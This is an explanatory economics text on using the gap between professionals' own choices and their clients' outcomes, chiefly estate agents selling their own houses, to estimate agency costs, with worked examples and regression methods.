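# Comparing agents' choices for themselves and for clients as a measure of agency costs

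## Agency costs and why an agent's own choices can reveal them

An agency cost is what people lose because one of them acts on another's behalf. An estate agent who sells a client's house and then her own has the same knowledge of local prices, list of buyers and skill at haggling in both sales. But nearly every extra dollar she wins on the client's house goes to the client, while she keeps any extra she wins on her own. If she advises the client to take the first decent offer but holds out for a better one on her own house, the difference between the two sales is a clue to what the client lost by relying on her. Economists and medical researchers have used such comparisons to estimate agency costs, which are otherwise very hard to observe.

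The agent is the person who acts or advises, and the client, whom economists usually call the principal, is the person she does it for. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party engages another to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes use that authority in ways the client would not have chosen. Jensen and Meckling open with a passage from 1776 in which Adam Smith compares how people look after their own money with how they look after other people's. Smith wrote that nobody should expect company directors to guard other people's money with "the same anxious vigilance" that partners give to their own.

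### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of three amounts, and a house sale can illustrate each. Suppose the house is worth about $400,000 and the agent earns a 3 percent commission (all figures in this example are invented).

Monitoring costs are what the client spends on watching and steering the agent. The seller might pay a surveyor $500 for an independent valuation to check whether the agent's suggested asking price is too low. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that she will not harm the client, or that he will be compensated if she does. She might pay $300 for a policy that reimburses sellers whenever she fails to pass on an offer. Residual loss is the money value of the shortfall that remains despite monitoring and bonding. If two more weeks of viewings would have raised the price by $8,000, and the agent talks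 the seller into accepting an offer now, he loses $7,760, the $8,000 less the commission he would have paid on it. The agency cost of the sale is then $500 plus $300 plus $7,760, or $8,560.

Agency costs exclude the agent's ordinary fee, which pays for her work. The line between the two is a little blurry, because Jensen and Meckling's broad definition of "monitoring" includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes that a client designs to control the agent's behavior.

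The three amounts also depend on one another. A seller who spends more on checking the agent will usually suffer a smaller residual loss, but more checking is worthwhile only while each extra dollar spent saves more than a dollar. Some loss will almost always remain when further checking stops being worthwhile. A small residual loss can therefore mean that the agent is well disposed toward the seller, or that the seller has spent a lot on watching her.

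### Why the residual loss is hard to observe

Spending on monitoring and bonding is recorded. Residual loss is harder to observe because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the best decision, and only the first is recorded. For example, a sale contract shows the price a house fetched, but no document shows what it would have fetched two weeks later.

For many services, the client cannot judge the work even after it is finished. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge before purchase, such as a coat chosen for its colour, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. Their definition, reproduced by Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2023) in *Contesting Fake News*, covers qualities that are worthwhile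 but "cannot be evaluated in normal use", so assessing their value requires further, costly information. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile if the organ is diseased. The patient feels fine afterwards either way and so cannot tell whether the operation was needed.

*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* makes the same point about cars. New brake shoes work equally well whether the old ones were faulty or the mechanic replaced them too early. Bad results are also poor evidence of how an expert behaved. A toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything, because a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

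Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three harms a customer can suffer. Undertreatment is when the customer needs a complex service but gets a simple one. Overtreatment is when he needs the simple service but gets the complex one, whose extra benefit to him is smaller than its extra cost. Overcharging is when he needs and gets the simple service but pays for the complex one.

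Whether a dishonest expert bills for work he did not do or does work the customer did not need depends on what the customer can see. Suppose a driver pays only if his car runs again and cannot see what the garage did. The garage profits most by making a cheap repair and billing for an expensive one, since fitting unneeded parts would add to its costs. If the driver follows the common advice to ask for the old parts back, false billing becomes difficult, and the garage does better by replacing a part that still worked. The driver now knows more about what the garage did, but he still does not know what the car needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that there might be no credence problem at all if the customer could diagnose the fault himself, and give the example of a patient with medical training.

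A house sale fits this description only partly, because the seller learns the price. But the agent's advice to accept an offer is still a credence good, since the seller cannot tell even afterward whether it was right.

Researchers can sometimes get around the problem by arranging a case in which they already know the right answer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them, or 27.8 percent, recommended treatment. Taxi rides allow a similar test because a map shows the shortest route. In one such study, about 45 percent of the drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent asked for more than the correct fare for the distance driven.

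These designs are strong, but they work only when a researcher can stage a case whose correct answer is beyond serious dispute. Even the dental figure depends on the judgement that the patient's teeth were sound. Researchers cannot stage the sale of a house whose best attainable price is known, or a serious illness for which doctors agree on one right treatment, so they need another proxy for the best decision in such cases.

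### The agent's own case as a benchmark

The choices an agent makes for herself are one possible benchmark for measuring agency costs, because a person who bears the full result of a choice has no reason to distort it.

The distortion can be large when the agent receives only part of the gain. Let *s* be her share of the sale price, *g* the amount by which further work would raise that price, and *c* the dollar value of the time and effort the work takes. She keeps working on a client's house only if *s* × *g* is greater than *c*, but on her own house whenever *g* is greater than *c*. Suppose her share is 3 percent and two more weeks of viewings take $600 worth of effort. The work is then worthwhile to her on a client's house only if it raises the price by more than $20,000, while on her own house any increase above $600 is enough. She would therefore pursue a gain between $600 and $20,000,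 such as the $8,000 in the earlier example, for herself but not for a client.

An agent's decision about her own house is an own-account choice, meaning that the results fall on her. The self-client gap is the measured difference between outcomes in professionals' own cases and in their clients' cases. When the agent's house and the client's house are alike, and the agent and the client know and want the same things, the gap estimates the residual loss.

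An agent's choice when selling her own house provides a benchmark: the decision that gains the most from the sale after subtracting the cost of her effort. This need not bring the highest possible price. An agent who hates giving up her weekends will skip some viewings of her own house too, and accept a bit less for it. The benchmark may also involve less work than a client would like. A seller who pays nothing for the agent's hours would like her to spend another $600 of effort to gain him $100, but on her own house she would stop when more work would cost more than it brought in.

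The difference between the two sale prices also leaves out two of the three parts of an agency cost, namely what the seller paid the surveyor and what the agent paid for her insurance. Anyone who wants the total has to add them separately.

### The owner who manages her own firm

Jensen and Meckling already reason this way about companies, starting with a manager who owns all of her firm. She may give up some profit to buy thicker carpets than the business needs, order supplies from friends, or keep a bigger computer than necessary to play with. Because the money is her own, she stops when another dollar of comforts is worth less to her than a dollar of wealth. If she sells 5 percent of the shares, that dollar of comforts costs her only 95 cents, so she buys somewhat more. An estate agent on a 3 percent commission is in the same position, but with a far smaller stake in the sale price.

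In the model, *V\** is the value of the firm under a sole owner-manager and *V′* is its value after she has sold part of it and changed her behaviour. The difference, *V\** − *V′*, measures the residual loss. It is also the whole agency cost here, because the simple version of the model assumes there is no monitoring or bonding.

Jensen and Meckling then argue that the owner bears the loss if buyers foresee it. Suppose the firm is worth $1,000,000 under its sole owner, she sells 40 percent, and her extra comforts reduce its value to $940,000. Buyers who foresee this will pay 40 percent of the lower figure, or $376,000, and her remaining 60 percent will be worth $564,000. Together these come to $940,000, so the whole $60,000 comes out of her wealth, although she gets some enjoyment from the comforts in return. A person selling a house is protected as these buyers are only if he can foresee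 how much the agent will hold back and bargain her fee down to match, which seems difficult for a credence good.

Comforts are convenient for the model, but Jensen and Meckling suggest that the more important conflict is probably over effort, because a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures. The estate agent's case is closer to this conflict, since the agent leaves two weeks of work undone.

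They also warn against reading a positive agency cost as proof of waste. The firm looks inefficient only when compared with an imaginary world in which agents obey at no cost. They liken this mistake to calling an economy inefficient because iron ore is scarce. To show waste, a critic would have to identify a workable arrangement that does better. Similarly, a client who loses $7,760 to his agent's impatience may still be far better off than if he had tried to sell the house alone.

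For Jensen and Meckling the sole owner was a step in an argument, and a footnote calls the case "only an expositional device". Ang, Cole and Lin (2000), in *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, made it the base line for a measurement. They took 1,708 small corporations from a Federal Reserve survey of small business finances and treated the firms whose manager was the only shareholder as having no agency cost. Then they compared the rest with these, using two accounting ratios: operating expenses as a share of sales, and sales as a multiple of assets. If sole owners spent 45 cents on running costs for every dollar of sales, and hired managers in similar firms spent 48, the implied agency cost would be three cents on the dollar, or $30,000 a year for a firm with a million dollars in sales. (Those two ratios are again invented, to show the arithmetic.)

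Agency costs were significantly higher in firms run by an outsider than in firms run by an insider. They fell as the manager's own share of the firm rose, and they rose with the number of shareholders not involved in management. They were also lower when banks monitored firms more closely, though this effect was weaker. All four effects are in the direction the theory predicts.

The study's weak point is that it compares different people running different firms. Bitler, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2005), in *Testing Agency Theory with Entrepreneur Effort and Wealth*, found that entrepreneurs hold larger shares of their firms when they have more wealth outside them and when the firms are less risky. Firms with a sole owner are therefore likely to differ from other firms in ways that could affect their expenses regardless of the manager's incentives. Using statistical methods meant to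 correct for unobserved differences between firms, they also found that effort rises with ownership and improves the firm's performance, which supports the mechanism.

A firm whose sole owner manages it avoids two kinds of conflict, which further complicates its use as a baseline. *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms* distinguishes "vertical" problems, between owners and managers, from "horizontal" ones, between controlling and minority shareholders. A firm with a hired manager and several owners can have both, and comparing it with the baseline does not separate their effects.

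Large listed companies provide no base case because they always have outside shareholders, so researchers can only compare larger managerial stakes with smaller ones. *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms* (2003) made this comparison and found that larger stakes went with better use of assets but had no significant effect on discretionary spending. The evidence from companies therefore supports the general idea better than it supports any particular figure for agency costs.

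Professional services allow a closer match, because members of one profession, and sometimes the same people, can appear on both sides of the comparison. Researchers have studied estate agents who sell their own houses as well as clients', and farmers who work both their own land and land they rent for a share of the crop. They have also studied physicians as patients, in ordinary treatment and at the end of life, as well as physicians' relatives, and have compared financial advisers' own portfolios with the ones they recommend. Other studies examine what pharmacists and chefs buy for themselves. These purchases involve no client, so they show how expert knowledge alone changes a choice.

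## Stating what the gap measures and choosing a comparison

Any such comparison begins with the difference between two averages. If houses that estate agents own sell for $412,000 on average and their clients' houses sell for $400,000, the self-client gap is $12,000. In symbols,

*G* = *Y*(own) − *Y*(client)

where *Y*(own) is the average outcome in the professionals' own cases and *Y*(client) is the average in clients' cases. The outcome might be a price, a rate of surgery or the yearly cost of an investment, and the sign that should worry a client varies with it. For house prices it is a positive gap. For surgery it is usually a negative one, since doctors may be avoiding operations that they perform on their patients.

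### Five sources of the gap

A conflict of interest is only one of five things that can make the two averages differ:

*G* ≈ *I* + *K* + *P* + *C* + *R*

*I* is the incentive effect, the part of the gap that arises because the agent's pay or other interests differ from the client's. The conflict can be sharper than the 3 percent share in the earlier example suggests. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) notes that a seller's agent in the United States typically kept only about 1.5 percent of each extra dollar of sale price after splitting the commission with the buyer's agent and her own firm.

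*K* is the information effect, which arises because the professional knows more than the client who must decide or consent. A seller may turn down an excellent offer in the first week because he does not know how rare such offers are, even if his agent honestly tells him to take it. The professional's knowledge includes which facts matter and how to reach a good decision from them, as *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) points out about pharmacists.

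*P* is the preference effect, which arises because professionals and clients want different things. An agent in no hurry to move might wait two months for a better price, while a client with a new job in another city would rather sell now.

*C* is the case difference, which arises when the professional's own house, illness or portfolio differs from the client's in ways the data don't capture. *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of missing information: details that appear nowhere in the data, such as an unpleasant view that a buyer can see, and details that researchers have but leave out of their calculation, such as a written description of the house.

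*R*, the role effect, comes from choosing for another person, even without a conflicting incentive. For example, an agent might steer a client toward a safe offer just because she would feel worse about losing his money than her own.

### One gap, two explanations

Suppose the gap is $12,000 in two towns, Easton and Marlow. In Easton, $5,000 of it comes from condition, because agents' houses have newer kitchens and drier basements. Another $2,000 comes from patience, because agents are happier to wait than their clients are. The remaining $5,000 is an incentive effect: agents talk clients into accepting offers too early. In Marlow, condition accounts for $9,000 and patience for $3,000, and agents treat their clients' houses exactly as they treat their own. (All these figures are invented, and the information and role effects are zero in both towns.)

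The sales records of the two towns look the same, with averages of $412,000 for agents' own houses and $400,000 for clients' houses. The towns differ in what clients' houses would have sold for if the agents had stood to keep the whole gain, which is $405,000 in Easton and $400,000 in Marlow. Nobody recorded that price. A researcher who attributed the whole $12,000 gap to incentives would overstate their effect by $7,000 in Easton and would wrongly accuse agents in Marlow, where incentives had no effect. More sales would not reveal the missing price, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

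If better data let researchers value the houses' condition correctly, the gap would shrink to $7,000 in Easton and $3,000 in Marlow. Marlow's agents would still look slightly disloyal until researchers also measured patience.

Real studies face the same difficulty. Using nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more than comparable houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. They considered whether agents might own better houses, work harder on them, be more patient or mind risk less. Patience alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, since a seller who gave up 3.7 percent to save 9.5 days would be discounting the future at about 140 percent a year. But patience could explain part of it, especially if some clients needed the money by a fixed date.

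A house's condition may matter more. Liu and colleagues first estimated that agents' own houses sold at a premium of 4.0 percent in Phoenix and 3.3 percent in Atlanta. When they controlled for the wording of the listings, the premium fell to 1.7 percent in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. On a $400,000 house in Phoenix, the premium would fall from $16,000 to $6,800.

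Some of the difference they removed may not have been harmless, however. The word "new" was common in listings for agents' own houses, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that agents are more likely to upgrade before selling. If an agent replaces her own worn counters because she knows the work will pay for itself, but never suggests this to clients, part of the difference in condition is a loss to them. A researcher should therefore count as case differences only the features that the agent's advice could not have changed.

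### When the parts do not add up

The five parts add up exactly only if the size of each does not depend on the others, but incentives and information often depend on each other. Suppose a seller loses $5,000 because his agent wants a quick sale and he cannot tell a poor offer from a good one. Giving the agent the full gain from a higher price would remove the loss. Giving the seller everything the agent knows would also remove it, because he would then ignore her bad advice. Each change is worth $5,000 by itself, but both together are still worth only $5,000. Adding the two values gives $10,000, so the sum needs a correction of minus $5,000, called an interaction.

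Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, build this dependence into a model of childbirth. In its simplest version, the obstetrician's threshold for recommending a caesarean differs from the medically best point by half the extra profit on the operation times the probability that the patient is uninformed. The distortion disappears if there is no extra profit or the patient is certain to be informed. The study therefore varies both factors in a two-by-two calculation instead of estimating each effect separately and adding them.

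A milder interaction arises when agents own bigger houses and also sell them for more per square foot. If agents' houses average 2,200 square feet and sell at $110 a square foot, while clients' houses average 2,000 and sell at $100, the gap is $42,000. The three-part split Jann gives for comparing two groups assigns $20,000 to the extra space at the clients' price, $20,000 to the extra price on the clients' space, and $2,000 to the interaction, which is the extra price on the extra space.

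That split starts from the clients' houses. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, also start from the other group, which here gives $22,000 for space, $22,000 for price and an interaction of minus $2,000. Both versions are correct, so anyone who reports the size of a part should name the reference group. The simple sum is a fair approximation in this example, where the interaction is about 5 percent of the gap, but a bad one in the misleading advice example, where the interaction is as large as the loss.

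### The right benchmark for residual loss

The right benchmark is the choice someone would make with the agent's knowledge, the client's preferences and the client's full stakes. The choices agents make for themselves are useful only as a stand-in for this benchmark, and they are not part of Jensen and Meckling's definition of residual loss.

Each part of the benchmark is necessary. A client choosing without the agent's knowledge would repeat his own mistakes, and an agent following her own preferences might hold out for a higher price when the client doesn't want to wait. If she bore only part of the result, the conflict of interest would return. "Knowledge" here means what a competent agent could have known at the time and used correctly, so the benchmark excludes hindsight and professional error. The agent's hours still count as a cost.

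Researchers in medicine and retail use similar standards. Johnson and Rehavi write that an ideal test would compare the treatment a patient received with the one her physician believes she would demand if perfectly informed, but that this is often impossible to observe even afterward. Bronnenberg and colleagues define an informed choice as buying the national brand only if its true extra value to the household is at least its extra price. In their example, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29, which is $4.30 more than the store brand. Suppose a shopper buys Bayer because he believes it is worth $5 more to him, but its true extra value to him is $1. He loses $3.30. If Bayer really is worth $5 more to him because he enjoys the familiar brand, he loses nothing, even if pharmacists all buy the store brand for themselves.

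An agent's own choice matches the benchmark only under these conditions:

- She bears the same gains and losses in her own case as the client bears in his.
- She knows what a competent agent would know, and makes no mistake in using it.
- She wants what the client wants, and has the same patience and attitude to risk.
- Her house, illness or portfolio resembles the client's in everything that affects the best choice.
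- Her personal involvement does not cloud her judgement, as it might if she were too fond of her own house to price it sensibly.

House sales nearly meet the condition on stakes, but medicine meets it only in a weaker sense. Johnson and Rehavi note that insured physicians, like other insured patients, do not pay the full cost of their own care. These physicians' choices can still show what a similarly insured patient loses by knowing less. But they are a poor guide to how much treatment is worth its cost to society, because an insured physician may accept care she would refuse if she had to pay for it in full.

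By this benchmark, the incentive effect is a loss to the client. The role effect is a loss if it moves the decision away from what the client wants. The information effect also hurts the client, but it counts as an agency cost only to the extent that the agent could have passed on what she knew. Preference effects and case differences are not losses, because the best decision for the client differs from the best decision for the agent.

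Residual loss is also an amount of money, while the gap may be a number of operations or may omit something the client cares about. A gap in sale prices, for example, omits the cost of waiting longer for the money. Levitt and Syverson subtracted that cost, using a discount rate of 20 percent a year, which reduced the premium from 3.7 percent to 3.2 percent.

### Four comparisons

Studies that compare professionals with clients differ in who chooses, who advises and whether the choices have real consequences. The table lists four kinds of study.

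| Comparison | Example | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent's own and client cases | An estate agent sells her own house and her clients' houses | The agent's skill and knowledge | Differences between the houses; differences in preferences; the role effect |
| A professional as another professional's client | A physician gives birth in an obstetrician's care | The obstetrician's pay scheme; the fact that she is treating someone else | Differences in health and preferences; choice of doctor; favours to colleagues |
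| A professional as an ordinary shopper | A pharmacist buys aspirin | The products, shops and prices; the absence of an agent | Differences in taste; what an agent would do with a client's ignorance |
| Stated choices for oneself or for a client | Physicians read a written case and say what they would choose for themselves or for a patient | The facts of the case; the physicians' training | Whether they would act as they say; whether preferences or the role effect explain a difference; the effect of real pay |

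Comparing an agent's sales of her own houses with her sales for clients comes closest to isolating the effect of her stake. But researchers must compare each agent with herself, because agents who sell their own houses may be better negotiators than the average agent. When Levitt and Syverson made this adjustment, the price gap fell from 3.7 to 2.9 percent and the extra time on the market from 9.5 to 6.5 days, so differences between agents do not explain most of their result. The adjustment does not account for differences between the houses.

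An obstetrician treating another physician has the same conflict of interest as with any other patient, but the patient is better informed. If other patients receive more of a profitable operation than physicians do, the excess may be supplier-induced demand, meaning care that a provider persuades a client to accept but that a fully informed client would refuse. One weakness of this comparison is that obstetricians may take extra trouble over fellow doctors, which would produce a gap even if other patients received ordinary care. Johnson and Rehavi found some evidence against this explanation but could not entirely exclude it.

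Pharmacists' purchases of aspirin can be used to measure at most the effect of information, and only if informed and uninformed shoppers face the same choice and have the same true preferences. To approximate these conditions, Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases in the same retail chain, market and quarter, and matched national brands with shop brands that had the same recorded features, such as active ingredient and form. Their estimates do not easily apply to other fields. Even within their study, knowledge mostly affected purchases related to the buyer's own subject, and people who knew the ingredients of headache remedies were no more likely to buy shop-brand salt or sugar.

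Stated choices are the easiest way to make cases alike, because every physician can read the same description. But a physician's answer on a questionnaire has no consequences for her and earns her no fee, so this comparison is better suited to studying preferences and the role effect than to estimating how a payment scheme affects patients.

### Zero gaps and positive gaps

Clients can lose money even when the self-client gap is zero, because advisers may make the same mistakes with their own money. Suppose an adviser puts $100,000 of her own money and $100,000 of a client's into a fund that charges 1.5 percent a year, when an equivalent fund charges 0.2 percent. Each of them loses $1,300 a year, so the gap is zero. The client's loss still counts, even if the adviser sincerely believed the fund was a good choice, because the standard is what is best for the client.

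An agent can also harm a client by selling his house just as she would sell her own. If she enjoys holding out for the highest price and does so for everyone, a client who needs cash for his next house may suffer even though she worked just as hard for him. There is no gap because she has imposed her own preferences on his sale. A gap can also disappear when opposite effects cancel. If agents neglect repairs on their own houses, making them worth $5,000 less than clients' houses, but stronger incentives raise agents' own sale prices by $5,000, the two average prices will be equal.

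A positive gap does not prove disloyalty either, as Marlow's honest agents show. Even a true incentive effect need not involve deceit. An agent who holds fewer viewings because her commission does not justify the effort may still give honest advice about every offer. Levitt and Syverson argue that agents give clients misleading advice, because agents' own houses took longer to sell, whereas extra effort should have sold them faster. But Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in selling time in Atlanta, or in Phoenix outside the housing bust, so that argument may not apply in every market.

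## Making the agent's own case comparable with the client's: house sales and farm plots

Researchers compare agents' own houses with the clients' houses that most resemble them in the records, because they can't observe the same house being sold both for a client and for an agent who owns it. Levitt and Syverson did this for 34 Chicago suburbs, using houses listed between 1992 and 2002.

Levitt and Syverson's data came from the local multiple listing service, a shared database in which agents advertise houses to one another. It records the price, dates and features of each house, and whether the listing agent has an ownership interest in it. They dropped entries with obvious errors and any house that sold twice within three years, since the owner may have bought it to renovate and resell. Sellers withdrew about 22 percent of the roughly 127,000 remaining houses without selling them. A few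 more exclusions left 98,038 sales, and in 3,330 of them an agent was selling her own home.

Within the same city and year, agents' houses sold for about 13 percent more than other people's and took 24 days longer to sell. Much of this is a case difference. Agents tend to own larger and newer houses than even their neighbours on the same block, with more fireplaces and master bathrooms. To remove such differences, Levitt and Syverson estimated this equation:

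*y* = *β* × *Agent* + *γX* + *κ* + *λ* + *e*

Here *y* is the logarithm of the sale price or, in a separate calculation, the number of days on the market. *Agent* is 1 if the agent owns the house and 0 otherwise. *X* lists the house's recorded features, and *γ* gives the value of each. *κ* is the general level of prices in that city in that year, *λ* is a constant for the city block, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. *β*, the number of interest, is the difference between an agent's house and a client's house with the same recorded features on the same block. When *y* is the logarithm of the sale price, a *β* of 0.037 means a premium of about 3.7 percent.

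Levitt and Syverson added the controls in stages:

| Controls | Agents' price premium | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| City and year only | 12.8% | 24.2 |
| Plus size of the house | 4.8% | 16.9 |
| Plus age, style, materials and amenities | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| Plus keywords from the listing | 3.8% | 10.3 |
| Plus city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |

Controlling for size alone removes almost two-thirds of the price gap. The later controls change the gap much less, although the full set explains about 96 percent of the variation in prices, up from 86 percent with size alone. This stability is encouraging, but less so because the records don't describe the inside of each house well.

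### Turning the premium into money

The median house in the sample sold for $208,000, so a premium of 3.7 percent is worth about $7,700. A client's loss is smaller than that, because he too would have had to give something up to get a higher price.

First, he would have waited longer for his money. At 20 percent a year, a delay of 9.5 days costs 20 × 9.5 ÷ 365, or about 0.5 percent of the price. Subtracting this leaves the 3.2 percent mentioned earlier, or roughly $6,700. Second, he would have paid commission on the extra $7,700. At the usual total rate of 6 percent, this comes to about $460, which reduces the loss to around $6,200.

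The choice of discount rate matters little here. Levitt and Syverson solved (1 + *r*/365)^9.5 = 1.037 to get the 140 percent mentioned earlier, the rate at which waiting would cancel the whole premium. The measure of waiting matters more, because the 9.5 days apply only to houses that sold, and agents' houses were slightly less likely to sell. When Levitt and Syverson included the days that unsold houses spent on the market, agents' houses averaged 135 days per sale and other houses 111. They did not adjust that difference for the features of the houses, so it probably overstates the extra wait. But if the true difference were 24 days, waiting would cost 1.3 percent and the premium would fall to 2.4 percent.

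Agents may also put more work or money into selling their own homes. Levitt and Syverson acknowledge that their 3.2 percent estimate would then be too high as a measure of the value of the agent's knowledge. If agents typically spend $2,000 more on repainting their own houses, $2,000 of the $6,200 only covers that extra spending.

Whatever difference remains is a loss to the client, but most of it is not a loss to society, because the buyer pays less for the house. It also doesn't show that the client should have sold without an agent.

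*Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) measures the net effect of hiring an agent, using 755 sales of homes on Stanford University's land, where every seller could use the same free listing service with or without a broker. It compares sales of the same home over time and finds that using a broker lowered the price by 5.9 to 7.7 percent. Only university staff could buy these homes, and only 133 of the sales involved brokers, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. In an ordinary market of that period, hiring an agent also got the house into the main listing service, which could be worth more to a seller than the agency cost.

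### How much hidden quality could explain

The premium would be misleading if agents' houses were better in ways the records don't show. Levitt and Syverson tried to estimate how much this could matter by extending the trend in their results. Between the third and fifth rows of the table, the premium fell from 4.2 to 3.7 percent while the share of price variation explained rose from 88.6 to 95.8 percent. If the premium kept falling at that rate until the equation explained all the variation, it would end at 3.4 percent and the extra time on the market at 5.7 days.

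This calculation assumes that the missing features are related to agent ownership in the same way as the features added between those rows. Most of the added explanatory power came from the city block, which reflects schools, crime and transport but not the state of the kitchen. From the second row to the fourth, where the controls describe the house itself, the premium fell by one percentage point while explanatory power rose by only 4 points. Extending that trend would bring the premium below 3 percent. The bias could be larger than either figure implies, since an unrecorded renovation could be more closely related to agent ownership than anything in the data.

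Neither differences in agents' skill (see the previous section) nor run-down houses explain most of the premium. When Levitt and Syverson removed 15,232 homes whose listings contained phrases such as "handyman special", the premium was still 3.6 percent.

Another check compares blocks. A seller surrounded by nearly identical houses can learn a lot from his neighbours' sale prices, so his agent has less of an advantage. Levitt and Syverson sorted houses into 21 styles and measured how mixed the styles were on each block. The premium on agents' own houses was 4.3 percent on the most varied third of blocks, 3.9 percent on the middle third and 2.3 percent on the most uniform third, where agents' houses didn't take significantly longer to sell. This fits the theory that agents exploit what their clients don't know. But hidden quality could produce the same pattern, because houses on a mixed block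 probably also differ more in unrecorded ways.

The evidence about buyers is harder to explain by house quality alone. When the buyer had no agent, the premium on agents' own houses rose from 3.3 to 5.2 percent, while clients' houses sold for no more than usual. Levitt and Syverson suggest that agents bargain hard with uninformed buyers when selling their own houses. When selling for a client, they have reason to bargain less hard, because an agent whose buyer has no agent keeps both halves of the commission and doesn't want to lose the deal.

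Finally, they found that the premium fell from 4.9 percent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 percent in 2000–2002, as the internet gave sellers easier access to recent prices. This trend did not continue in later data from other cities. In estimates that did not use listing text, Liu and colleagues found that the premium in Phoenix rose from 2.4 percent in 2000–2003 to 4.9 percent in 2010–2013, when sellers could look up far more online.

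### What the listings reveal

The strongest challenge to the Chicago result comes from the written description in each listing. Levitt and Syverson controlled for 61 words and phrases chosen in advance, many of them vague praise such as "amazing" and "beautiful". Liu and colleagues instead let a statistical procedure choose from the 2,000 most common words in the listings, excluding words like "the" and "and".

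An ordinary regression with 2,000 extra variables can fit chance patterns, so they used a method called LASSO, which penalises every word it keeps. It finds the values that minimise

Σ(*p* − *xβ* − *dτ* − *wθ*)² + *m* Σ|*θ*|

where *p* is the logarithm of the price, *x* is the usual list of features, and *d* marks a house that an agent owns, so that *τ* is the agents' premium. Each entry in *w* is 1 if a particular word appears in the listing and 0 if it doesn't, and *θ* holds the values of the words. The first sum is the usual squared error. The second is the penalty, and *m* sets its severity. A word that improves the predictions by less than its penalty gets a value of exactly zero and drops out.

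Selecting words only for their power to predict prices could still leave the premium biased. If "new" were only weakly related to price but much more common in agents' own listings, the procedure might drop it, and the premium would then include the value of the new fittings. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second selection to find the words that predict whether an agent owns the house. They kept every word from either selection, 1,057 in Atlanta and 1,167 in Phoenix, and then estimated the premium in an ordinary regression without the penalty.

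Many of the selected words describe things a buyer could check. In Phoenix, "granite slab" and "travertine floors" were associated with higher prices and were more common in agents' own listings, while "estate sale" and "need TLC" were associated with lower prices and were less common in those listings. Controlling for the selected words reduced the Phoenix premium to 1.7 percent, compared with 3.1 percent using Levitt and Syverson's list.

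Liu and colleagues tested whether the number of variables alone had caused the drop by shuffling the descriptions so that each house received another house's text. Among occupied houses in Phoenix, the premium was 3.5 percent without text, 1.6 percent with the correct text and 3.6 percent with the shuffled text, so the real descriptions contain relevant information about the houses.

Comparing two sales of the same house also helps deal with hidden quality, because the location and layout stay the same. But the house's condition can change, so a study still needs to know whether, for example, someone replaced the kitchen between sales. In Phoenix, this comparison gave a premium of 2.9 percent for agents' own houses, which fell to 1.3 percent when Liu and colleagues accounted for the words in the listings.

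The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that earlier researchers had wrongly attributed the effect of missing variables to agents' superior information. The evidence for this is good in Phoenix, where more than half of the premium disappeared, though the remaining 1.7 percent was clearly distinguishable from zero. The Atlanta result is less informative than it looks, because the premium there was 1.2 percent with a standard error of 1.2. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small discount to a premium of about 3.6 percent, a range that includes both zero and Levitt and Syverson's 3.2 percent.

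Listing text is also an imperfect record of quality, because an agent chooses what to write. Bian, Waller and colleagues (2017), in *Why Disclose Less Information?*, studied listings in central Virginia and found that agents used fewer words and photographs for their own homes than for clients'. They argue that too much detail about a distinctive, expensive house can put off buyers with other tastes, but that clients may mistake a short listing for laziness. An agent's own kitchen may therefore have granite that the listing doesn't mention. If agents leave out good features more often when they sell their own homes, the text will understate the quality of those homes, and the premium that remains after controlling for the text will be too high.

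Hidden quality alone does not explain why agents' houses in Chicago took 9.5 days longer to sell, because a feature such as an attractive kitchen should help a house sell quickly. Better houses combined with some extra patience could explain both the higher prices and the longer wait. If quality accounted for enough of the Chicago premium to leave only 1.7 percent, as in Phoenix, waiting 9.5 days for it would imply a discount rate of about 65 percent a year instead of 140. That rate is still too high for patience to be the whole explanation, but it leaves less for bad advice to explain.

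It is also unclear whether agents' houses generally take longer to sell. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005), in *Conflicts between principals and agents*, found that they sold at a premium but did not take longer. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' estimates, mentioned earlier, agents' houses took only 0.1 days longer in Atlanta and 1.5 days longer in Phoenix over the full period with the words included, though about 11 days longer in the Phoenix bust. One would expect a premium without a longer wait if agents' houses are better or if agents work harder to sell them.

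### Different clients, relatives and tenants

The gap also depends on who the clients are. Xie (2018), in *Who Is “Misleading” Whom in Real Estate Transactions?*, found that in Indiana, clients' homes sold faster and for less than agents' own mainly when the clients were institutions. These institutions were eager to sell and would accept a lower price for speed, so part of the gap reflected the clients' preferences. But the differences came mostly from agents with little or moderate experience, which the clients' eagerness does not obviously explain. A researcher should at least separate institutions from households before attributing the gap to disloyal agents.

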